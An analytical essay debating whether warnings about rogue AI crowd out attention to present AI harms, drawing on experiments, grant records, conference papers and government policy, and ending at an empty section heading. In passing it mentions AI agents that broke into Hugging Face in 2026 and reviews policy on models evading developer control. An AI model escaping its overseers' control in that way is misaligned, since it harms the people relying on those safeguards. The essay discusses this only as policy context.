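Riedl worried mainly about money. He said that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk are already among the best funded and can influence governments, industry and philanthropy. Sara Hooker, then head of the non-profit research lab Cohere for AI, agreed that the warnings take visibility and resources from people working on the flaws of models already in use, such as false statements and poor performance in other parts of the world. But she also said that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at a large machine-learning conference that May, and that the few researchers who raised it felt marginalized. If so, the topic had not yet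 crowded out much other work in that part of the field, and her fear makes more sense as a prediction about funders.

Nature's June 2023 editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" was largely about law-making. As Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, the editors argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race, weakens calls for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of rules. The Atlantic's "AI doomerism is a decoy", published the same month, was also about regulation. The word "decoy" implies a deliberate diversion, but the suspicion that AI companies are creating one is a separate charge about their motives.

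Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the pause letter's questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control "valid long-term concerns", according to Techdirt, but said that people had repeatedly used such concerns to divert attention from present harms. He also expected the letter's hype to make companies lock down their models further, which would make security problems harder to address.

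### Finite attention

Richards and colleagues gave the fullest version of the argument in their Noema essay. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to collect around one subject. Calling extinction from AI a "global priority" means asking society to move it near the top of the list, which must push other problems down. The problems they name are AI's effects on workers, privacy and cybersecurity, biased decisions by AI, its misuse by authoritarian governments, and problems outside AI such as climate change.

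A small shift in prominent scientists' priorities can become a large one if journalists, funders and students follow them. A few hundred signatures would hardly change what the rest of the world worked on if everyone chose priorities independently. However, people who adopt these scientists' concern about AI may also become concerned about harms other than extinction.

A legislature might hold 40 hearings on AI in a year, 10 on rogue AI and 30 on present harms. If it would have held 40 hearings without warnings about rogue AI, all of them on present harms, the warnings reduced the hearings on present harms by 10. If it would have held only 20, all on present harms, because fewer lawmakers would have been interested in AI, the warnings increased them by 10. The hearings held are the same in both cases, so counting them would not reveal which effect the warnings had. Richards and colleagues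 concede that talk of rogue superintelligence could help draw lawmakers and the public to AI safety, though they worry that such an emotive subject might backfire.

Critics also argue that rules aimed at rogue AI could undermine other rules. A government that fears an autonomous system spreading across networks might restrict the open release of models and their training data, which could make AI less transparent to outsiders and protect large companies from competition. A funder might require researchers to fill in questionnaires about existential risk, which could keep them from asking whether their results are reproducible or whether their models amplify social biases.

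The example of open release is harder for proponents to answer than the general point about attention, because the conflict would remain even if lawmakers had unlimited time. A legislature can't both allow and forbid the release of the same model. It could give independent auditors access to models that companies keep private, which would preserve some of the transparency that open release offers, but less of the competition.

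Richards and colleagues end by arguing that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known risks, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention doesn't explain this asymmetry, since an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on rogue AI. The claim makes more sense if it is about side effects. They think that solving present problems, such as AI-driven manipulation, would also make a later catastrophe less likely, whereas preparing for a superintelligence would do little for the people AI harms now. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, however, and they expect some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation, to be useful soon.

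Promises about AI can also draw attention to the future. The AI Now Institute argues in *The AGI Mythology* that companies' promises of imminent artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people, skew debates about how AI is affecting society. If that is right, present harms would lose some attention even if nobody warned about rogue AI.

### The argument from urgency

On the day of the extinction statement, Lazar and colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that any signatory who thought existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone should want companies to shut their data centers at once. But they believed most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. In that case, they argued, the harms already happening should come first,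 because people can reduce them now. They also doubted that a society unwilling to deal with existing AI could cope with future AI. They wrote that extreme risks should be "part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it".

This leaves out a danger that is perhaps 10 or 20 years away and takes that long to prepare for. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, reply that 20 years is little time to build global institutions, and that people routinely plan for climate change on that timescale. A problem's urgency depends on when the work has to start, which may be long before the harm arrives.

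In 2023, Lazar and colleagues recommended concentrating on existing AI systems and their immediate successors because people could study those. Preparation requires some idea of what to prepare, but this argument was stronger then than it would be now. By July 2026, existing systems included the agents that broke into Hugging Face. That breach came nowhere near causing extinction, but it gave researchers a real failure of control to study, and it makes it harder to assume that all such failures depend on some later advance.

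### Several risks at once

Dan Hendrycks answered the critics on the day the statement came out, saying that societies can manage multiple risks at once. He told O'Brien of the Associated Press that people could deal with the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI products while starting to address possible catastrophes. He compared the signatories to nuclear scientists who urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, who have each led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or its sister institute, made a similar argument in their reply to Nature. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) calls it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once.

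This answer works well for worry, but less well for front pages or parliamentary time. Hendrycks himself treated attention as limited when he explained why the statement was so short. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes him as saying that a long menu of proposed interventions "dilutes the message". He could consistently believe that readers have little patience but governments have plenty of staff. Still, if extra proposals can dilute a message, critics can reasonably fear that warnings about extinction will dilute their message about present harms.

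People have asked Yoshua Bengio to stop talking about catastrophic risks, telling him that the subject would leave no attention for anything else. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he answers that a democracy has many discussions at once, and that people don't normally ask others to stop talking about climate change for fear of harming the discussion of child labor. He adds that threats to democracy and human rights deserve much more attention than they get.

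He is right that silence is a lot to ask of someone who believes the danger is real. His comparison with climate change and child labor is less convincing, because those two issues mostly occupy different experts, officials and reporters, whereas rogue AI and biased AI may come before the same committee in the same bill.

Other proponents argue that the two kinds of work overlap. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside call ongoing harms and catastrophic risks deeply intertwined. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an October 2023 paper, also rejects "either/or", arguing that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions. In one scenario that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, a company in a race saves money on information security, its AI system leaks, and somebody malicious gets hold of it. A rule requiring the company to secure its systems would help whether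 that person wanted to run a scam or make a weapon.

Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for the statement, cite the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles to look for fraud, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, and pushed them into poverty by demanding money back. They trace such present harms to two causes that could also produce a catastrophe: nobody knows how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition and weak accountability give people incentives to use them anyway. They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and research on social effects.

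Audits are Brauner and Chan's best example of a measure that could address both present harms and rogue AI, since auditors have already exposed bias in face recognition and could also test whether a system tries to escape control. Human oversight might also have helped the Dutch families. But a government that monitored large uses of computing power would probably have missed the tax office's fraud profiles, and an auditor with two weeks still has to choose which tests to run. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

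Some proponents have supported their critics' proposals. In *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, the Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the extinction statement, backed two ideas from an AI Now Institute letter: legal liability for developers and a requirement that people be able to override harmful AI decisions. A person could support both without having an opinion about rogue AI.

In 2022, before the argument became so public, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued that existing AI could make existential catastrophes more likely by changing who holds power and damaging the information people rely on, even if nobody ever built a machine as intelligent as a person. A country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts, for example, may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. This makes it harder to separate present harms from existential risk, but it doesn't clearly favor the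 proponents. If present harms increase existential risk, even somebody who cares only about extinction has a reason to work on them, which is close to what Richards and colleagues recommend.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues restate the crowding-out claim as a formal argument, which they call the Distraction Argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows from these premises, so they test both by asking, for each effect, whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

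| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry | Not necessarily; investment could support work on both |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; they are prominent, but so are academics and others | Probably not; they already had power and money | It could, but companies in many industries do this |
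| Companies steer the debate toward future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful; OpenAI allegedly restricted what staff could tell regulators instead | Somewhat, if they played down current harms |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | The evidence suggests otherwise | The evidence suggests otherwise | In principle |

They also reject the second premise, because attention and resources aren't always zero-sum. Rules on present harms might reduce existential risk too, and some early measurements suggest that interest in existential risk might spread to other risks. They allow for some trade-offs. For example, someone focused on present harms might want developers to remove bias and toxic material from training data, while someone focused on existential risk might consider this ineffective. They still conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

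Swoboda and colleagues have good reason to doubt the claims about cause. ChatGPT brought investors, worried scientists and frightened headlines at about the same time, so their arriving together shows little about which caused which. The paper's argument about politicians is less convincing. It points out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. But a bill takes up a good deal of lawmakers' time before it reaches a governor, even if he vetoes it. Newsom also vetoed the bill partly because he thought it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialized models, which resembles the critics' own complaint.

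The reconstruction also leaves out much of the critics' argument. Three of the four effects concern companies, executives or investment, which fits the Nature editorial fairly well. None concerns research grants, which were Riedl's main worry, or people copying one another's priorities, which is central to the Noema essay. A reader could accept every cell in the table and still agree with Richards and colleagues. The omission seems to come from the choice of sources rather than from one author's job at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper cites the Noema essay only for its separate argument about checkpoints.

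### Who deserves the budget?

Proof that money is moving from work on present harms to work on rogue AI would show that the two compete for funding, but not that anyone had made a mistake. Hospitals often move money between wards, and whether they should depends on the patients' needs.

Imagine that a foundation has one grant to give. If it funds work on present harms, the grant will spare 1,000 people from serious harm. If it funds work on rogue AI, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the grant will prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise kill 8 billion people. With *p* as the probability that such a catastrophe is coming, the expected number of people spared is

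*p* × 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 × *p*

The two grants are equal when *p* is 12.5 percent. People who agree completely about how scarce money is can still disagree about which grant to give. Someone who puts the probability at 20 percent expects the rogue-AI grant to spare 1,600 people and will want to give it, while someone who puts it at 1 percent expects it to spare 80 and will think the foundation is neglecting people who need help.

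The one-in-a-million figure matters just as much, and nobody knows what it should be. If the grant were ten times as effective, the break-even probability would fall to 1.25 percent. Lazar and colleagues were partly arguing about this figure when they wrote that people can reduce present harms now. The example also treats a wrongful arrest as equal to a death, which favors present harms. It ignores that present harms fall mostly on people who are already badly off, which Whittaker would say is the central issue.

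Richards and colleagues object to this way of reasoning when the stakes become infinite. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell is infinitely bad. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so the greatest imaginable disaster would always take priority. The objection is fair when someone puts an infinite value on human survival. It doesn't apply to the example above, where the loss is enormous but finite and a low enough probability reverses the answer.

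Critics also point out that an asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing it and concentrate on more pressing problems. But astronomers can estimate the danger from craters and known orbits. There is no such record for rogue AI, and experts disagree widely about the risk.

Price and Connelly think this uncertainty calls for more caution. They argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They recall that NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. They also recall that managers overruled the engineers who warned against launching Challenger in 1986. For AI, they suggest an upper limit on risk based on commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

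The comparison is rough, as they say, and it isn't clear what would count as a flight. Their rule also doesn't address Richards and colleagues' objection, because it only shows when people may ignore a risk altogether. Richards and colleagues wanted some research to continue and objected only to making extinction a global priority, and a risk that is far too large to ignore can still deserve less money than another.

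Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that both sides state their disagreement using a grid that places risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Critics could then argue that proponents give too much weight to runaway AI and too little to discrimination, which does damage if attention is scarce. Proponents could dispute the weights or deny that attention is scarce. The two sides might also agree to acknowledge the risk of extinction but tolerate it for now, or to support a single law covering both risks.

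Sætra and Danaher doubt that everyone would accept the invitation. A better estimate of *p* would not change the minds of Emily Bender, who has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, or of some critics who think that choosing which risks to put on the grid is already a political act.

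## Has attention to rogue AI in fact reduced attention to present harms?

Warnings about rogue AI have probably not reduced ordinary readers' attention to present harms. In experiments, people who read warnings about an AI catastrophe did not become consistently less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. Most of the critics, however, had newspapers, foundations or legislatures in mind. Nobody has run a comparable test on those institutions, and the evidence from their records is mixed.

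### What warnings do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI's existential risks, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

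In February, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question combined two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

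| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about existential risk | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

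The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would look significant by chance.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a drop in perceived impact in May, just missed the threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the rough 95 percent confidence interval was −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely among Americans. But the June experiment included no Britons, so if the British half of the May sample produced the drop, nobody has checked whether it was real.

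Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports the same ordering from a survey in which about 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 American voters rated 18 risks. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging.

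Warnings about extinction may also do little to move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least mobilizing theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. If so, a campaign about extinction is unlikely to draw many volunteers away from one about chatbots and children, though it could still compete for donors.

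### Why a survey can't stand in for a legislature

Participants in these experiments could give every risk a 10, but most versions of the crowding-out claim are about editors, funders and legislators, who have to choose among risks.

The experiments also don't test the process that worried Richards and colleagues, in which scientists, journalists and funders copy one another's priorities. Each participant read five headlines alone and answered questions, whereas a program officer at a foundation hears about a subject from colleagues, applicants and rival funders for months before changing what the foundation supports. A similar experiment on institutions such as parliaments would be impractical, because researchers would have to randomly choose which ones heard warnings about rogue AI and shield the rest from them.

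Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release than in the title of her article, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Freire and colleagues think the experiments are evidence against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise, official agendas and regulators' attention.

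*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the prominent critic Arvind Narayanan's response to the experiments. He says he "was wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks the worry about distraction has proved unfounded both for individual opinion and for the coalitions that lobby governments. In his view, advocates of AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate. His admission deserves some weight, but it is one observer's reading of events.

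### News, searches and followers

Coverage of AI became more alarming after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles containing language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and that warning language became up to three times as common. The count includes every kind of danger, so it can't show whether stories about rogue AI displaced stories about bias.

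*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) comes closer to answering the question because it sorts news coverage by type of risk. Compared with academic papers, news coverage put more emphasis on tangible social harms, including misuse and misinformation, and less on technical failures of AI systems. This is evidence that the press doesn't focus almost entirely on rogue AI, but it doesn't show whether journalists would have covered social harms even more without warnings about rogue AI.

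Swoboda and colleagues base part of their case on measurements that an AI governance researcher posted online in late 2023. The researcher, whose work was closer to existential risk than to AI ethics, complained that both sides had asserted their views without looking at any evidence. The post collected five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism.

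People searched for most of the AI-ethics advocates and organizations on the researcher's list at least as often after the spring of 2023 as before. To separate the effect of the warnings from the general excitement about AI, the researcher fitted a statistical model to search data from January 2022 onward. The model estimated by how many standard deviations searches for 14 topics changed when searches for existential risk rose by one.

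| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

For ten of the 14 topics, the interval includes zero. The researcher named copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention, and noted that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero, and that topic is much closer to the critics' concerns. The effect is small, and searches for AI ethics rose over the whole period.

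None of these estimates is strong evidence, because the model assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects both searches for existential risk and searches for the other topic. A single newspaper profile of Bender that mentioned extinction would violate that assumption. The researcher accepted that the model was wrong in this respect and called the results weak evidence.

The Twitter figures have a similar problem. AI-ethics advocates gained followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, and Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump. But all three were prominent opponents of the extinction warnings, so new followers may have found them through that debate and taken no interest in the work on wages and housing.

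The comparison with environmentalism is the least conclusive of the five. Defenders of the warnings sometimes say that nobody accuses people who worry about climate catastrophe of distracting from littering or the loss of birds. The researcher suspected that this was just because few environmentalists care only about the immediate problems. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so it is possible that concern about climate change has taken attention from something urgent. But one air pollution expert says that rich countries turned to climate change after getting their air pollution under control, and that poor countries never stopped paying attention to theirs.

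By the time the researcher published these results, they no longer thought the question important. They argued that the dispute over distraction would end if people agreed on how large the risks were. This seems hasty, because two people might agree that a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening and still need to know whether discussing it publicly would keep legislators from hearing victims of present harms.

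### Grants and papers

Mark Riedl and Sara Hooker worried most about diverting money from present harms, and some of the relevant funding records are public. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, both major funders of work on present harms, gave larger grants to several organizations in the field in 2023 than they had before.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
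| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years | $114,000, then $443,000 |
| Ford, DAIR | $1 million over 3 years | $1.1 million over 2 years | $333,000, then $550,000 |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $200,000 over 2 years | $350,000 over 2 years | $100,000, then $175,000 |

Ford awarded both of its 2023 grants in August, after the extinction statement. In November ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they set no timetable.

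This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in funding but poor evidence about slower changes. Foundations can take months to approve a grant and years to change their priorities, and MacArthur may have made its 2023 decision before the warnings began. The table also covers only three organizations, all already well known. The researchers Hooker worried about, who study how models fail in other parts of the world, may have had a much harder time.

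Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 as purely about AI safety, 2,959 as purely about AI ethics, and 609 as a mix of the two.

There are more ethics papers than one would expect if rogue AI had crowded out ethics research. But the totals combine years before and after 2023, and much of what Roytburg and Miller count as safety, such as making models robust to unfamiliar data, has little to do with rogue AI. They also found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had done work that touched on both, so the two fields may compete for some researchers' time as well as for students and grants.

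Safety, ethics and mixed papers together made up about 6 percent of the papers published at the conferences. Safety and ethics would each have more attention to gain from the other 94 percent than from each other.

### Official agendas

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest version of the institutional argument. It argues that the governments of rich countries built their most influential AI initiatives around technical safety and speculative catastrophes, leaving a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Its examples are Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, a set of G7 talks on AI. The paper argues that these agendas reflect private interests and geopolitical priorities as well as fear.

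To show what was missing from the summit and the G7 talks, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 academic papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories, from discrimination to damage to the environment. The review establishes that researchers had documented a wide range of harms. It doesn't measure how much attention officials gave those harms, because it didn't count what officials discussed.

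The summit's program partly supports the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organizers said beforehand that they did not mean to minimize problems such as bias and misinformation, which they thought other international processes and national governments could handle better. That division of work is sensible if those other bodies do address these problems.

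A House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Roytburg and Miller similarly complain that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias. They cite the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a study for governments that Yoshua Bengio chaired. But that report has a section on bias, immediately before its section on loss of control, and further sections on privacy, jobs and the environment. Critics can still argue that it should have said more about bias.

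#### The European Union

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, and the law came into force in August 2024. Most of it concerns present harms. It bans social scoring and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Clearview AI built the database behind Randal Quran Reid's arrest this way. The law also sets strict requirements for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

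Lawmakers added rules for the most powerful general-purpose models during the 2023 negotiations, when warnings about rogue AI were at their height, but they kept the older provisions. In this case, the newer worry mostly led them to add rules rather than drop existing ones.

The code of practice that explains the new rules gives critics a better example. The final version, from July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination, a present harm, but the final version dropped it and kept loss of control. That doesn't prove that one displaced the other, since the list could have included both, and the Act's rules on hiring and credit still address discrimination. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed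 postponing those rules to make compliance easier for businesses.

#### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first large test in America of the claim that attention to rogue AI crowds out attention to present harms. It required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms shifts money and "legislative attention" away from existing ones. She still called the order "quite comprehensive".

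President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) says that his administration treated such policies as barriers to innovation. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration also told the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. Official attention to some present harms therefore fell because the new administration disliked that work, not because it was preoccupied with rogue AI. The LessWrong post that quotes Narayanan argues that the crowding out runs the other way, because hostility to AI ethics had made "safety" a dirty word in Washington and hurt people worried about extinction. It offers no measurements either.

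Federal action since then has covered both kinds of risk. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Such deepfakes were among the harms that Bender and Hanna had asked lawmakers to address. A June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models before release, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

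States have done more, passing only one AI-related law by 2016 but more than 131 by 2024. Migineishvili and colleagues analyzed all 18 reports that state AI committees had published and compared them with a large collection of research papers on AI risk.

| Risk | Research papers that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
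| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Compromised privacy | 59% | 44% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |

No committee mentioned the central idea of rogue AI, so in these reports, at least, it can't have displaced discussion of discrimination. The committees focused more on AI's benefits. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly each report discussed benefits and risks in each part of the economy. For government services, the reports together received 83 percent of the possible points on benefits and 58 percent on risks. For farming, they discussed benefits but no risks. Enthusiasm about AI may therefore be a bigger obstacle than alarm for people who want legislators to spend more time on present harms.

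The comparison is limited because it sets the reports against research, not against earlier reports. Warnings about rogue AI could also influence legislators without appearing in a committee's report. In the autumn of 2025, for example, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the largest models, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. Two weeks later he signed another law, passed in the same legislative session, that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide.

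#### The United Kingdom

The clearest case of an official body turning away from a present harm is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government launched at the 2023 summit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but on serious risks with security implications. The government presented the change as part of its plan for economic growth.

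The institute dropped bias from its work in the same year that it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and it is central to worries about rogue AI. Critics of the focus on rogue AI might see the institute's change in priorities as what they had predicted.

But most of the government's examples of serious risks involved people misusing AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud or child sexual abuse. Criminals already use AI for fraud and to make abusive images, so the change drew attention to some present harms and away from bias. The split between rogue AI and present harms doesn't describe this decision very well, because the government preferred problems it could call matters of security.

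### The autumn of 2026

Fears about AI escaping control dominated public debate in the autumn of 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face. If those fears displaced all other concerns, we would expect officials to have paid little attention to harm to ordinary users.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following a suit by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

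The lawsuits show that alarm about rogue AI did not stop officials from pursuing present harms, but they don't show what officials would have done without that alarm. More states might have sued if their staff had not also been answering questions about runaway agents. Fewer might have sued without the breach, which damaged OpenAI's reputation and made a lawsuit against it more popular. But Florida sued before the breach, and the other states may have started their investigations before it too, in which case the breach may have made no difference.

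### Records that could settle it

Researchers could get much closer to an answer by tracking the same institutions before and after surges of attention to rogue AI, such as those of spring 2023 and autumn 2026. They could count the hours of committee hearings, bills that reached a vote, grants, and news stories separately for present harms and rogue AI. They should compare amounts as well as shares. If stories about bias rise from 100 a month to 150 while stories about rogue AI rise from 10 to 150, bias falls from 91 to 50 percent of the combined total even though newspapers are covering it more.

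They would also need a comparison, because a new model or a scandal can raise interest in every AI topic. Suppose that newspapers in one group of countries report the warnings heavily, and their stories about present harms rise from 100 to 130 a month. In similar countries where newspapers mostly ignore the warnings, such stories rise from 100 to 150. In a before-and-after count, the warnings would appear to have added 30 stories a month. The comparison suggests that they reduced coverage by 20 stories a month, provided that coverage in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

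Timing could help to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the technology. The extinction statement came 11 weeks after the release of GPT-4, so monthly data on news and hearings might distinguish the two, though annual data would not. Some warnings also appear on days when a war or an election dominates the news. If coverage of present harms falls less after those warnings than after others, that would be evidence that warnings crowd it out.

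The most useful records may be ones institutions don't usually publish. Foundations know which applications they rejected and what they funded instead, and legislative leaders know which bills ran out of time at the end of a session. If program officers' notes from 2023 showed that they rejected a project on biased hiring software because the money had to go to existential risk, critics would have the direct evidence they have lacked so far.

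## Do AI companies gain from warnings about rogue AI?

AI companies probably gain something from warnings about rogue AI, but not quite in the way critics first described. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023 while competing to build more powerful systems, so people asked how they benefited from it. A common answer was that they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Since then, the companies have mostly lobbied for lenient rules.

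Lazar and colleagues made this charge on the day the statement was published. They wrote that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from people who use it to accumulate power and wealth, and that the industry leaders who signed were best placed to do that. These leaders had also proposed regulations that would "further cement their power". Lazar and colleagues compared them to Prometheus, who brought people fire, but wrote that these "Prometheans" also want to profit from the fire and "be trusted as the firefighters".

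Bender and Hanna see the warnings as corporate publicity. In Scientific American they complain that companies justify talk of extinction with unscientific research reports. One of their examples is a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, made by OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested. People worried about rogue AI then cite such papers as evidence of danger, so the public hears a company's promotional claims presented as expert warnings.

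Critics say that warnings about rogue AI benefit AI companies by advertising the power of their products, leading to rules that protect established companies, and making those companies look like the only ones competent to contain the danger.

### Does danger sell?

In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) restated the charge after the Hugging Face breach. She argues that hype about AI "stokes the kind of awe that gets funding", and that weapons makers and cult leaders profited from predictions of apocalypse long before AI companies did. In her reading, OpenAI should have admitted that it had made a weapon and committed a crime with it. Instead, it presented the agents as a mysterious creature that it had discovered and needed more resources to control, while investors could still see that it had a weapon.

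Some warnings also serve as sales pitches. Quartz counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in a January 2026 essay on AI's dangers by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The capability it describes might attract business customers even as it might frighten governments.

Fear is a doubtful way to win customers, though. A bank choosing an AI agent would rather not hear that similar agents have attacked another company. ChatGPT's success also gave investors a reason to invest apart from the warnings. Nobody seems to have measured whether warnings raise a company's sales or share price, so the claim that they do is plausible but untested.

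Houser also suspects that a slowdown in AI development would give some companies more time to raise revenue before they sell shares to the public. But Anthropic didn't wait. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the company went public in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The timing supports a different complaint, which the media scholar Karpf makes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale.

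### Rules that keep competitors out

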